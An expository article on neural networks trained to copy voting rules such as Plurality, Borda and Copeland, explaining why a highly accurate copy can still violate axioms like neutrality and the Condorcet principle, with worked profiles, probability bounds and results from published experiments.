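# Accuracy versus normative correctness: why a network that copies a voting rule may break the rule's principles

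## Voting rules, axioms and networks trained to copy a rule

A voting rule takes voters' rankings of the candidates and selects one or more winners. Voting theorists compare rules by their axioms, which are precisely stated principles, such as that the candidates' names must not affect who wins. In the past decade, economists and computer scientists have trained neural networks to reproduce voting rules from examples, and some do so very accurately. But even an accurate copy often breaks the rule's principles.

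Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained a network on elections labelled with the winners under Plurality, the rule that elects the candidate with the most first places. The network output exactly Plurality's winners in about 95% of new elections. Under Plurality, renaming the candidates changes the winner's name but not who wins. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried fifty random renamings on each election they checked, and in about a fifth of those elections, renaming changed which candidates the network elected.

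### Profiles and three voting rules

In voting theory, n voters each rank all m alternatives in a finite set A (candidates, policies, restaurants) from best to worst, without ties. The list of all n rankings is a profile, P = (P₁, …, Pₙ). A voting rule is a function F that assigns to every profile a non-empty set F(P) of winners, which can contain more than one alternative because alternatives can tie for first.

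Most research on learned voting uses three rules, each of which elects the alternative with the highest score. Plurality gives an alternative one point for each voter who ranks it first. With m alternatives, Borda gives m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for a last place. Under Copeland, an alternative's score is the number of others it beats, where x beats y if more voters rank x above y than y above x.

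If three voters rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a, plurality elects a, with three first places against two for b. Under Borda, a gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, b gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and c gets 2, so b wins. Under Copeland, a beats both b and c by three votes to two, and b beats c by five to zero, so a wins with two pairwise victories against one for b and none for c.

If two more voters join, both with c > b > a, Plurality still elects a, with three first places to two each for b and c. Borda gives a 6 points, b 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 and c 2 + 4 = 6, so b wins. Copeland also elects b, which beats a by four to three and c by five to two. Since c also beats a by four to three, Plurality has elected the one candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Borda pointed out in 1784 that Plurality can do this (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Voting Methods*).

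### Five axioms

The three rules disagree on tiny elections, and the ballots alone can't determine which rule to use. Axioms provide criteria for choosing between them. Below, n(x > y) is the number of voters in P who rank x above y.

- Anonymity: F(π(P)) = F(P) for every permutation π of the voters. Exchanging voters' ballots among them does not change the winners.
- Neutrality: F(σ(P)) = σ(F(P)) for every permutation σ of the alternatives. Renaming the alternatives renames the winners in the same way and changes nothing else.
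- Condorcet principle: if some x has n(x > y) > n/2 for every other y, then F(P) = {x}. An alternative that beats every other by a majority, head to head, must be the only winner. Such an alternative is a Condorcet winner.
- Pareto principle: if n(x > y) = n for some x, then y is not in F(P). An alternative that every voter ranks below some other alternative must not win.
- Independence: if x is in F(P) and y is not, then y is not in F(P′) for any profile P′ in which each voter ranks x and y in the same order as in P.

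The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the least obvious. In the lecture slides *Impossibility Theorems*, Endriss (2019) explains that if x prevents y from winning in one profile, x must also prevent y from winning in any other profile where each voter ranks x and y the same way, even if their rankings of the other alternatives change.

All three rules satisfy anonymity and neutrality, because each only adds up counts that do not depend on who cast a ballot or what the alternatives are called. They also satisfy the Pareto principle. If every voter ranks x above y, then y has no first places, so its Plurality score is zero. Its Borda score is at least n points below that of x. Since x beats y and every alternative that y beats, y cannot have the highest Copeland score.

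Copeland satisfies the Condorcet principle, since a Condorcet winner beats all m − 1 other candidates and no other candidate can do the same. Borda violates it in the five-voter profile, where it elects b although a is the Condorcet winner. Plurality violates it in the seven-voter profile, where it elects a although b is the Condorcet winner.

None of the three rules satisfies independence, because each can change its result between a and b when no voter has changed the order of those two. Copeland elects a and not b in the five-voter profile. If one of the three voters with a > b > c switches to c > a > b, then c beats a by three to two, a still beats b by three to two, and b beats c by four to one. Each alternative now has one win, so b ties for first with a and c. Borda elects b in the original five-voter profile, but if all three of those voters switch to a > c > b, a wins with 6 points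 to c's 5 and b's 4. Plurality fails on the seven-voter profile if the last two voters switch from c > b > a to b > c > a, which lifts b over a by four first places to three.

A network trained on Plurality can violate neutrality even if it correctly outputs {a} for the five-voter profile. Exchanging the names a and b on every ballot gives a profile in which three voters rank b > a > c and two rank a > c > b. A neutral rule that elected a before must now elect b. If the network outputs {a} again, the candidate with three of the five first places loses only because her name changed.

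Breaking an axiom is not always a defect. Whether a Condorcet winner should always win has been disputed since Borda and Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as still unsettled. In one of Condorcet's own examples, with 81 voters, A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 41 to 40 and also beating C, but B has the higher Borda score, 109 to 101. The mathematician Donald Saari defends B. He argues that 33 of the ballots cancel out because they form balanced cycles, in which each candidate takes first, second and third place equally often. Of the 48 that remain, 28 rank B first and 20 rank A first. Anyone who accepts this argument will want a rule that sometimes passes over the Condorcet winner, and a network that copies Borda well must pass over the Condorcet winner in the same cases as Borda.

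### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule for two or more voters and three or more alternatives satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle and independence together. This follows from a version of the theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 for procedures that output a complete social ranking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). *Impossibility Theorems* (Endriss, 2010), a set of slides, gives this version, which covers rules that output a set of winners, and credits it to A. D. Taylor. With three or more alternatives, a rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and independence must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite is always the only winner. An anonymous rule for two or more voters cannot be a dictatorship, because the winner would change if the dictator exchanged ballots with a voter who has a different favourite.

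The proof shrinks a group of voters until one is left. A group is decisive if, for any x and y, y loses whenever all the group's members rank x above y. By the Pareto principle, the whole electorate is decisive. Any decisive group of two or more can be split into two parts. Consider a profile in which the first part ranks x > y > z, the second part ranks y > z > x, and everybody outside the group ranks z > x > y, with any further alternatives at the bottom. The whole group ranks y above z, so z loses. If x wins, then because only the first part ranks x above z, independence implies that z loses in every profile in which exactly those voters rank x above z. If x loses, then y wins, only the second part ranks y above x, and the same reasoning applies to that part. In either case, a smaller group can keep an alternative from winning, and a further lemma extends this power from one pair of alternatives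 to all pairs. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single decisive voter.

Arrow's theorem applies to learned rules as well as handmade ones. A network that satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle on every profile must violate independence somewhere, however it is trained. A violation of independence is therefore weak evidence of a poor copy, since Plurality, Borda and Copeland violate independence too. A violation of neutrality is stronger evidence, because all three rules satisfy neutrality.

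### Imitation training

In imitation training, a network learns from profiles labelled with the winners that an existing rule picks. Most earlier work on learned voting took this route, according to *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026), which calls it "behavioral cloning". An early example is *Neural networks would ‘vote’ according to Borda’s Rule* (Burka, Puppe and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment with 7, 9 or 11 voters and three to five alternatives.

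The procedure begins by sampling a profile, because there are too many profiles to list. Three alternatives and seven voters give 6⁷ = 279,936 profiles, and four alternatives and eleven voters give about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. The largest elections that Hornischer and Terzopoulou used, with seven alternatives and 77 voters, have more than 10²⁸⁵ possible profiles.

The probability of each profile depends on the sampling model. Impartial culture draws each voter's ranking independently and uniformly at random, so every profile is equally likely. The Mallows model fixes a reference ranking and makes a voter's ranking less likely the more pairs of alternatives it reverses. A parameter φ sets the spread, and *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes that φ = 1 gives impartial culture and φ = 0 gives identical votes. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) describes the urn model,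 in which an urn starts with one copy of each of the m! rankings of m alternatives. After each draw, the ranking goes back with α · m! extra copies, which makes it more likely to be drawn again. Euclidean models place voters and alternatives at points in space, and voters prefer nearer alternatives. Impartial culture is the simplest of these models and the least realistic, because real voters' opinions tend to be correlated.

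The experimenter then runs the chosen rule on the sampled profile and records the winners as the label. This takes very little computation and never produces a wrong label, so the experimenter can make as many examples as computing time allows. In their first experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained each network for 15,000 steps of 200 profiles each, or three million profiles in all.

The rankings then have to be converted into numbers. Burka and colleagues wrote each ranking as a string of yes-or-no answers, one for each pair of alternatives. With three alternatives, the questions are whether a is above b, whether a is above c and whether b is above c. The ranking a > b > c becomes 111 and b > c > a becomes 001, so the five-voter profile is 111 111 111 001 001. Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead gave each alternative its own string with a single 1. With three alternatives, these are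 100 for a, 010 for b and 001 for c. They wrote the strings in the order of the ranking and filled the unused places with zeros when an election had fewer voters or alternatives than the maximum.

The classic network for processing these numbers is the multi-layer perceptron, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result becomes an input to the units in the next layer. The perceptron that Hornischer and Terzopoulou used for their largest elections has about half a million weights. Its last layer outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each alternative, which estimates the probability that the alternative is among the winners. Every alternative above 0.5 goes into the winning set.

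The last step is to correct the network. Suppose the rule is Plurality and the network outputs 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.1 for c on the five-voter profile. The decoded winning set is {a, b}, but the correct one is {a}. A loss function measures the error. The usual choice here, binary cross-entropy, adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network assigned to the correct answers, which gives −ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 − ln 0.9 ≈ 1.82, mostly from b. Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The cycle repeats with new profiles.

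No step in this cycle involves an axiom, and nothing in the perceptron's design makes it treat an election the same way when the candidates' names change. When a and b exchange names, the string for the five-voter profile changes from 111 111 111 001 001 to 011 011 011 110 110, and nine of the fifteen digits are different. The two profiles describe the same election, but the network receives them as different inputs, and only training can make its outputs consistent. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* states more generally that a perceptron given the flattened profile guarantees neither anonymity nor neutrality. The network in the opening case averages over the ballots, so the order of the voters cannot matter, but its design gives no such protection against a change in the candidates' names.

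### Measuring fit and measuring principle

Accuracy is the share of test profiles on which the network outputs exactly the rule's winning set. If the rule elects {a} and the network outputs {a, b}, the output counts as an error.

The axiom satisfaction rate is the share of sampled profiles, among those where the axiom applies, on which a check finds no violation. The Condorcet principle applies only where there is a Condorcet winner, and the Pareto principle only where all voters agree in ranking some alternative above another. Independence applies wherever at least one alternative loses, and anonymity and neutrality apply everywhere. Hornischer and Terzopoulou estimated each rate from 400 profiles. They could check the Condorcet and Pareto principles from the profile and the output alone, but the other three axioms require comparing outputs across profiles. There are too many ways to reorder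 77 ballots to check them all, so they tried 50 random reorderings of the voters for anonymity, 50 random renamings of the alternatives for neutrality, and 256 altered profiles for each pair of a winner and a loser for independence. A profile failed if any of these tests found a violation.

This kind of check can miss violations but cannot produce false ones, so if anything the rates make the network look better than it is. However, the neutrality test is more demanding than the accuracy test because it requires 51 outputs to be consistent with one another, while accuracy depends on only one. With 400 profiles, a rate near 80 percent has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small compared with the gap in the opening case.

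The same measurement works on ordinary rules. Under impartial culture, with up to five alternatives and 55 voters, Borda satisfies the Condorcet principle on 95.5 percent of the profiles where it applies. A perfect copy of Borda would have the same rate, apart from sampling noise. Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore report the difference between the rule's rate and the network's when they test copies.

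Accuracy measures how closely the network matches what the rule does. Normative correctness means obeying the principles that justify the rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou call an accurate network that breaks the axioms "descriptively good" and "normatively bad". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting procedures trained by gradient methods, likewise warns that axioms used as evaluation metrics "can sharply diverge from the training objective".

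The principles matter because people can appeal to them to defend a rule. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and several theorems show that conditions of this kind single out particular rules or families of rules. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two candidates, majority rule is the only method that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto principle and a condition under which extra support for a leading or tied candidate makes that candidate the sole winner. H. P. Young proved in 1975 that the rules which award points by position, such as Plurality and Borda, are the only ones that satisfy anonymity, neutrality and two conditions on how the results of separate electorates combine. Conditions like these can help answer a losing candidate who asks why Borda was the right rule. The same answer does not work for a network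 that agrees with Borda in 95 elections out of 100, because the network may not satisfy the conditions.

An imperfect copy of a voting rule can still satisfy normative principles. Black's rule, for example, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winners otherwise. It chose the same winners as Borda in 95.1 percent of the 10,000 profiles that Hornischer and Terzopoulou sampled under impartial culture, so it would be about as accurate a copy of Borda as their network was of Plurality. Yet Black's rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle on every profile. It also satisfies the Condorcet principle, which Borda does not.

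## What an accuracy score implies about the axioms

A high accuracy score guarantees more for some axioms than for others, depending on how many profiles it takes to expose a violation. The Condorcet and Pareto principles are single-profile axioms, because one profile and its winners can show a violation. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) calls such axioms "intraprofile" and tests only these in its study of committee elections. Neutrality, anonymity and independence are cross-profile axioms, because a violation shows only when the winners of different profiles are compared. Accuracy limits violations of single-profile axioms fairly well, but a network can break neutrality or anonymity almost everywhere while getting nearly every winner right.

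Below, F is the copied rule, G is the rule the trained network computes, and e is the network's error rate, the share of profiles P on which G(P) differs from F(P).

### Single-profile axioms

Suppose F satisfies a single-profile axiom. Wherever G elects the same winners as F, G satisfies the axiom too, because the axiom restricts only the winners at each profile. Every violation is therefore an error, so G violates the axiom on at most a share e of all profiles. If the axiom applies to a share c of profiles, G violates it on at most a share e/c of those.

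For the Condorcet principle, c is the chance that a profile has a Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture with three alternatives and many voters, c ≈ 0.912. A random ballot ranks a given alternative, a, first or last with probability 2/3, in which case a's comparisons with the other two alternatives go the same way, and in the middle with probability 1/3, in which case they go opposite ways. The two comparisons therefore have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a large electorate, a's two majority margins behave like normal variables with that correlation, and both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 0.304. Each of the three alternatives is equally likely to be the Condorcet winner, so c is three times that probability. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, trace the three-alternative formula back to Guilbaud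 in 1952. With seven alternatives, c is at least 63 percent, according to a result by Fishburn that *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites.

Copeland always satisfies the Condorcet principle. A network that copies Copeland with 95 percent accuracy can therefore violate the principle on at most 5/0.912 ≈ 5.5 percent of profiles that have a Condorcet winner with three alternatives, and at most 5/0.63 ≈ 7.9 percent with seven. The network reaches these limits if all its errors are on such profiles, since any wrong answer there is a violation. The bound is looser for the Pareto principle, because a network can elect the wrong alternative without electing one that every voter ranks below another.

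The Condorcet bound is probably tighter for real electorates. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* calls impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites an argument that it significantly underestimates how often Condorcet winners exist. In simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and spatial preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three alternatives and 59 percent of the time with fifty.

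The bound is useless when c is smaller than e. This can happen with the Condorcet principle when a few voters rank many alternatives. Under impartial culture with three voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number of alternatives m grows (Pittel 2025, *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, sharpening earlier results by Robert May and Lisa Sauermann).

For the Pareto principle, c, the share of profiles to which the principle applies, can be tiny even in ordinary elections. With 11 voters, the chance that all of them rank x above y is 1/2¹¹. Five alternatives form 20 ordered pairs, so the principle applies to at most 20/2,048 of profiles, just under 1 percent. A network with 99 percent accuracy could therefore break the principle in every election where it applies. With 55 voters, c is below one in a thousand trillion, and no realistic accuracy score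 can show whether the network obeys the principle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes a related difficulty in training, since axioms often constrain rare profiles that a finite sample may never include.

This rarity also affects how to interpret a Pareto test. Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew the number of voters at random, from one up to a maximum of 55 or 77, and tested only profiles where the Pareto principle applied. Under impartial culture, nearly all of these profiles must have had fewer than ten voters, so a perfect score is evidence about small electorates. Caiata and colleagues instead divide violations by all sampled profiles, whether or not the axiom applies. Their violation rate therefore cannot exceed e, but a low rate may mean only that the axiom seldom applies.

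### Neutrality and anonymity

To see how errors affect neutrality, we can group each profile with all the versions of it produced by renaming the candidates. Every renaming except the trivial one changes every ballot, so each group contains m! profiles. Under impartial culture, all the groups are equally likely.

Suppose F is a neutral rule and the network G gives one wrong answer in a group, on profile Q, and copies F correctly on the rest. Any other profile P in the group becomes Q under some renaming σ, so neutrality would require G(Q) = σ(G(P)). But G(P) = F(P), so σ(G(P)) = σ(F(P)) = F(Q), which is not what the network outputs on Q. Neutrality therefore fails at P, although the network's answer there is correct. It also fails at Q, because renaming the output on Q does not give the outputs on the renamed profiles, so one wrong answer causes violations at all m! profiles in the group.

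A group without errors contains no violations, because F is neutral. The violation rate is therefore at most the share of groups with an error, which is at most m! × e. A network reaches this limit if it makes at most one error per group. With five alternatives, each group has 5! = 120 profiles, so a network with one error in every group is 99.2 percent accurate (119/120) but violates neutrality on every profile. The corresponding accuracy is 83.3 percent for three alternatives, 95.8 percent for four and 99.98 percent for seven.

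This is the worst case when the network must respect every renaming at once. Accuracy gives a much better guarantee for a single random renaming. The two outputs match if the network is right on both P and σ(P), and it is wrong on each with probability e, so the probability of a mismatch is at most 2e. At 95 percent accuracy, at least 90 percent of single renamings leave the outcome as it should be. With k renamings the bound is (k + 1)e. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried 50 renamings on each profile, so their bound is 51e, which guarantees nothing once e exceeds 2 percent.

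Trained networks fall between the worst case and the best. The network in the opening case had an error rate of 4.6 percent and passed the neutrality test on about four-fifths of profiles. If its errors had been independent across profiles, it would have given 51 correct answers in a row on only 9 percent of elections with seven alternatives. Averaged over one to seven alternatives, as in the experiment, fewer than half of the elections would have passed. The errors must therefore cluster, with several in some groups of profiles and none in most. They plausibly cluster around near-ties, since *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that small changes to a profile near a decision boundary can flip the winner.

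All these bounds depend on a sampling model that treats the alternatives alike. The "identity" model in the study by Caiata and colleagues gives every voter the same ranking in every profile, a₁ > a₂ > a₃ and so on. A network electing a committee of k members could ignore the ballots, always choose the first k alternatives and score 100 percent. It would fail completely on a profile with the alternatives renamed, but this model never generates one. Caiata and colleagues avoided the problem by renaming the alternatives at random in every training profile.

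For anonymity, each group contains every reordering of the same ballots, so the groups are far larger. With seven voters and three alternatives, there are 279,936 profiles but only 792 different collections of ballots. Six of those collections consist of seven identical ballots, so reordering them changes nothing. A network with one wrong answer in each of the other 786 groups would be 99.7 percent accurate and would violate anonymity on all but six profiles. With 55 voters and five alternatives, the same construction needs an error on fewer than one profile in 10⁶⁸. No test set could detect errors this rare, so an accuracy score gives practically no guarantee of full anonymity. The 2e bound still holds for a single random reordering, because the order of the voters doesn't affect a profile's probability under the impartial culture, Mallows, urn and Euclidean models.

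Independence has no such bound, because Plurality, Borda and Copeland themselves violate it. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's test under impartial culture, Borda satisfies independence on about 37 percent of profiles, and Plurality and Copeland each do so on about 28 percent.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* explains the gap between accuracy and axioms by noting that axioms "quantify over counterfactual profiles", while supervised training corrects one profile at a time. The survey mistakenly describes the violations that Hornischer and Terzopoulou found as occurring "under distribution shift or out-of-distribution tests", but they drew the test profiles from the same model as the training profiles. The one-error-per-group construction also shows that violations can occur without a distribution shift.

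### Inaccurate copies that keep the principles

The opposite combination is also possible. Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared several established rules on 10,000 profiles drawn under impartial culture and recorded how often each pair elected exactly the same winners. The rules included Stable Voting, which Holliday and Pacuit proposed in 2023, and Weak Nanson. Stable Voting takes into account the sizes of the head-to-head majorities. Weak Nanson repeatedly removes every alternative with a below-average Borda score.

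| Agreement (%) | Stable Voting | Borda | Weak Nanson | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's rule | 95.7 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Stable Voting | | 90.8 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Borda | | | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| Weak Nanson | | | | 92.4 |

All five rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle on every profile. Borda would score 85.7 percent as a copy of Copeland, well below the network in the opening case, yet it would never break neutrality. This score hardly depends on the sampling model, since it stays between 85.7 and 86.3 percent in all four models that Hornischer and Terzopoulou used.

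Some of this disagreement is only about ties. Stable Voting and Copeland elect different winning sets on 8.3 percent of profiles, but on 99.6 percent of profiles all of Stable Voting's winners are also Copeland winners. Stable Voting often picks one alternative where Copeland leaves several tied, and each such case counts as a complete error in the accuracy score.

Agreement can fall much further without any breach of neutrality or anonymity. In *The learnability of voting rules*, Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues (2009) describe a rule called flipped veto, which elects the alternative with the most last places. Apart from its alphabetical tie-breaking, it treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. They compare it with positional rules that give a higher place at least as many points as a lower one. They prove that, with m alternatives, no such rule agrees with flipped veto on more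 than 1/m of all profiles, which is 20 percent for five alternatives. If both rules elect x on some profile, x can be swapped with another alternative y on every ballot that does not rank x last. Flipped veto still elects x, because x keeps all its last places, but the positional rule now elects y. Each profile on which the rules agree therefore produces m − 1 profiles on which they disagree, and no two agreeing profiles produce the same one. Flipped veto is an absurd rule that satisfies both neutrality and anonymity, so these axioms alone do little to ensure that a rule is sensible.

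Borda and Black's rule elect different winners exactly when Borda passes over a Condorcet winner, which happened on 4.9 percent of all sampled profiles. In five runs of the axiom test, Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that Borda violates the Condorcet principle on an average of 6.2 percent of profiles with a Condorcet winner. These figures imply that c, the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner, is about 79 percent.

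If a copied rule has a violation rate v, the copy's rate must lie between v − e/c and v + e/c. For a copy of Borda with 95 percent accuracy, that range runs from zero to about 12 percent. Black's rule has a rate of zero, but a network with the same accuracy could pass over Condorcet winners twice as often as Borda does, and the accuracy score alone does not distinguish the two.

### What learnability theory adds

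Learning theorists ask how many examples a learner needs to approximate an unknown function. In the standard model, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the learner sees profiles drawn from a fixed distribution, together with their winners. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must then output a rule whose error rate on that distribution is at most ε. Procaccia and colleagues applied this model to voting, imagining a designer who can name the right winner for any profile but has no concise way to state the rule.

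Scoring rules, which award points by position, are efficiently learnable. The number of examples needed depends on the richness of the family, measured as the size of the largest set of profiles on which its rules can produce every combination of two rival answers per profile. For scoring rules with m alternatives, this size is between m − 3 and m, so the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in m. The learner turns each example into inequalities and solves them by linear programming.

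With three alternatives, suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place s points and a last place 0, so that s = 0 is Plurality and s = 1/2 is Borda. If three voters rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a, then a has 3 points and b has 2 + 3s. If the designer names a as the winner, s can be at most 1/3. If two more voters rank c > b > a, b's score rises to 2 + 5s, and if the designer still names a, s can be at most 1/5. Further examples narrow the range of s.

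If the designer intends Plurality and the learner arrives at s = 0.15, the learned rule will elect the wrong candidate in some close elections. It will still be anonymous and, except in perfect ties, neutral, because it gives the same points for the same position regardless of the candidate's name. These properties come from the family of rules to which the learner is confined, so they would hold even if the accuracy were terrible.

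Procaccia and colleagues also studied voting trees, which satisfy different axioms. In these trees, which resemble knockout tournaments, alternatives start at the leaves and the majority winner of each pairing moves up. Learning an arbitrary tree takes a number of examples exponential in m, but a polynomial number is enough for trees with polynomially many leaves. With an odd number of voters, any tree that includes every alternative elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, because that alternative never loses a pairing. But trees can break neutrality. Suppose a meets b and the winner meets c, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Then c wins only because of its place in the final. A learned tree can therefore be highly accurate but favour certain alternatives, or satisfy the Condorcet principle despite being inaccurate.

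Confining the learner to a principled family limits its accuracy if the target lies outside that family. With enough voters and alternatives, for almost every voting rule, no scoring rule agrees with it on noticeably more than half of all profiles. The proof relies on there being vastly more voting rules than scoring rules. Procaccia and colleagues caution that the result assumes impartial culture and that important rules may be exceptions. Copeland may be one, since Borda, a scoring rule, agrees with it on 86 percent of profiles in elections with up to five alternatives.

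They also considered the objection that a designer could simply state the properties she wants, and replied that this is rarely easier than giving examples because it would require a universal formal language for properties. But voting theory already has such a language for anonymity and neutrality, and the argument from groups shows that examples convey either property poorly unless the learner's family has it from the start.

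Later work extended PAC results to committee elections. According to *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026), Caragiannis and Fehrs showed in 2022 that several families of committee rules can be learned from only polynomially many examples, and in 2025 Xia studied how many samples proportionality axioms require. These guarantees also hold relative to the distribution of profiles.

A multi-layer perceptron is not restricted to a principled family in this way. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network with suitable weights can approximate any voting rule as closely as desired. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) discuss the corresponding results for three network designs that ignore the order of the voters, and prove the result for one, the Graph Isomorphism Network. On this basis they call such designs well suited to learning voting rules.

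The theorems establish that a network exists whose outputs are all within, say, 0.1 of the correct 0 or 1 on every profile. Rounding them at 0.5 would give exactly the rule's winners, so this network would satisfy the rule's axioms. But training may not find it. Training lowers the average loss on sampled profiles, which can still leave errors on some of them, and the group argument shows how much damage a few errors can do. The theorems also apply to every rule that violates the axioms. As Hornischer and Terzopoulou put it, networks are "dense in the space of all voting rules", and most of those rules violate neutrality.

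### What a sampled test can show

Accuracy doesn't settle how often a network satisfies the axioms, so one has to test them separately, and these tests are subject to sampling error. If the true satisfaction rate is p, an estimate from N independent profiles has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 400 profiles, the standard error is about 1 percentage point when p is 95 percent and 2.5 points when p is 50 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

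In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's figures for Borda, a single run of 400 profiles gave a Condorcet violation rate of 4.5 percent, while the average over five runs was 6.2 percent. The lower figure cannot be exactly right, because Borda and Black's rule differed on 4.9 percent of all profiles, and the violation rate among profiles with a Condorcet winner must be at least that high. The two estimates differ by about one and a half standard errors, which is ordinary noise. Estimates for independence vary more. For example, Stable Voting's satisfaction rate was 43.0 percent in the single run and 40.5 percent over five. Differences of two or three points between a network and a rule are therefore weak evidence.

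A test that finds no violations does not rule them out. If the true violation rate is v, the chance that 400 profiles contain no violation is (1 − v)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent at v = 0.75 percent. A perfect score on 400 profiles therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation rate is below 0.75 percent. For larger samples, 3/N approximates this limit well. With the 25,000 profiles per setting that Caiata and colleagues used, the limit is 0.012 percent.

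For cross-profile axioms, the limit applies to violations that the test can detect. If the network again makes one error in a group of 120 renamed profiles, 50 random renamings of a correctly answered profile will hit the error about 34 percent of the time. Four hundred clean results would then limit the true violation rate to about 2 percent. With seven alternatives, the group has 5,040 profiles, and 50 renamings will find a lone error about 1 percent of the time. Four hundred clean results then could not rule out violations on roughly three-quarters of profiles.

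With five alternatives, an experimenter can test neutrality on all 120 renamings rather than a sample. With 55 voters, testing anonymity could involve up to 55!, or about 10⁷³, reorderings, and a sample of 50 cannot rule out a rare error. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists as unsolved the question of how to certify that a learned voting rule satisfies such axioms "beyond finite-sample testing".

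## Experiments that measured agreement with a rule's winners

Most early experiments on learned voting reported only how often the network's winners matched a rule's winners. Burka and colleagues made this comparison in 2016 with an unusual aim. The axiomatic method had failed to settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, so they wanted to see which rule a trained network would follow, as a hint about which rule is the most natural, rather than to find a fast substitute for a voting rule.

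### Small networks that resembled Borda

The perceptrons in this experiment were tiny. Each had five hidden units (the units between input and output) when there were three alternatives, and 15 when there were five. For training, Burka and colleagues sampled 1,000 profiles with three alternatives, 3,000 with four and 10,000 with five. From each sample they kept the profiles with a winner of the required kind, such as a Condorcet winner or a unique Plurality winner, and used that winner as the label.

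The researchers trained five networks on each sample and counted an alternative as chosen if at least three of the five picked it, so the scores are for the networks' majority choices, not for a single network. A choice counted as agreement if it was among the rule's winners. This measure is more lenient than accuracy as used so far, because picking one of several tied winners earns full credit.

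Before the main experiment, Burka and colleagues tested two principles. Unanimity requires that an alternative every voter ranks first be the only winner. Every profile in this test had such an alternative, and the networks learned to name it without error. This task is easy because a unanimous favourite always has the highest possible Borda score. In the Pareto test, every profile had an alternative y that all voters ranked below some x, and the network had to name y. This is harder because y can have a higher Borda score than other alternatives. With six ballots x > y > z and one z > x > y, every voter ranks x above y, but y has 6 Borda points to z's 2. The networks named the right alternative in over 99 percent of profiles with three alternatives and in 94 to 96 percent with four. With five alternatives, they were correct in 62 to 73 percent of profiles, or 68 to 85 percent after the researchers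 doubled the hidden units to 30.

The Pareto test shows that a network can find a dominated alternative if trained to do so. Networks trained on a rule's winners have a different task, and Burka and colleagues did not check whether these networks ever elected a dominated alternative.

The main experiment compared the trained networks' choices with those of six voting rules on 1,000 new profiles per sample. For 11 voters, the agreement rates with three of those rules were as follows:

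| Training labels | Alternatives | Copeland (%) | Borda (%) | Plurality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winners | 3 | 91.4 | 96.8 | 87.1 |
| Condorcet winners | 5 | 87.6 | 93.7 | 69.4 |
| Borda winners | 3 | 91.4 | 98.3 | 87.8 |
| Borda winners | 5 | 87.1 | 95.7 | 68.6 |
| Plurality winners | 3 | 88.9 | 93.3 | 85.8 |
| Plurality winners | 5 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 72.3 |
| Profiles where all three coincide | 3 | 88.8 | 92.6 | 85.3 |
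| Profiles where all three coincide | 5 | 84.5 | 90.1 | 68.0 |

The networks agreed with Borda most often in every row, even when the labels were Plurality winners. With three alternatives, networks trained on Plurality winners agreed with Plurality less often than networks trained on Condorcet winners did. The last two rows are the clearest evidence that the labels did not cause the tendency towards Borda. Those training profiles had the same winner under all three rules, so the labels did not favour Borda, and the tendency must have come from the network, the encoding of the ballots or the training method.

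The networks were not dependable copies of Borda either. With five alternatives and 11 voters, the five networks trained on Plurality winners failed to reach a majority on 27 percent of profiles. The 94.4 percent agreement with Borda must have been calculated without those profiles, because the two figures add up to more than 100 percent.

### Why Borda is easy to approximate

Burka and colleagues warned that their result might show only that the perceptron suits the "linear" structure of Borda. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* similarly attributes the tendency toward Borda to common encodings and to how training proceeds.

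The encoding, with one digit per pair of alternatives, makes this explanation plausible. An alternative's Borda score is the number of times it ranks above another alternative, so a unit can compute it by adding up digits with equal weights. Adding up digits is not enough for a Plurality score, because the network has to check on each ballot separately whether all the digits involving an alternative favour it. With 7 to 11 voters, five hidden units give it little capacity for these checks.

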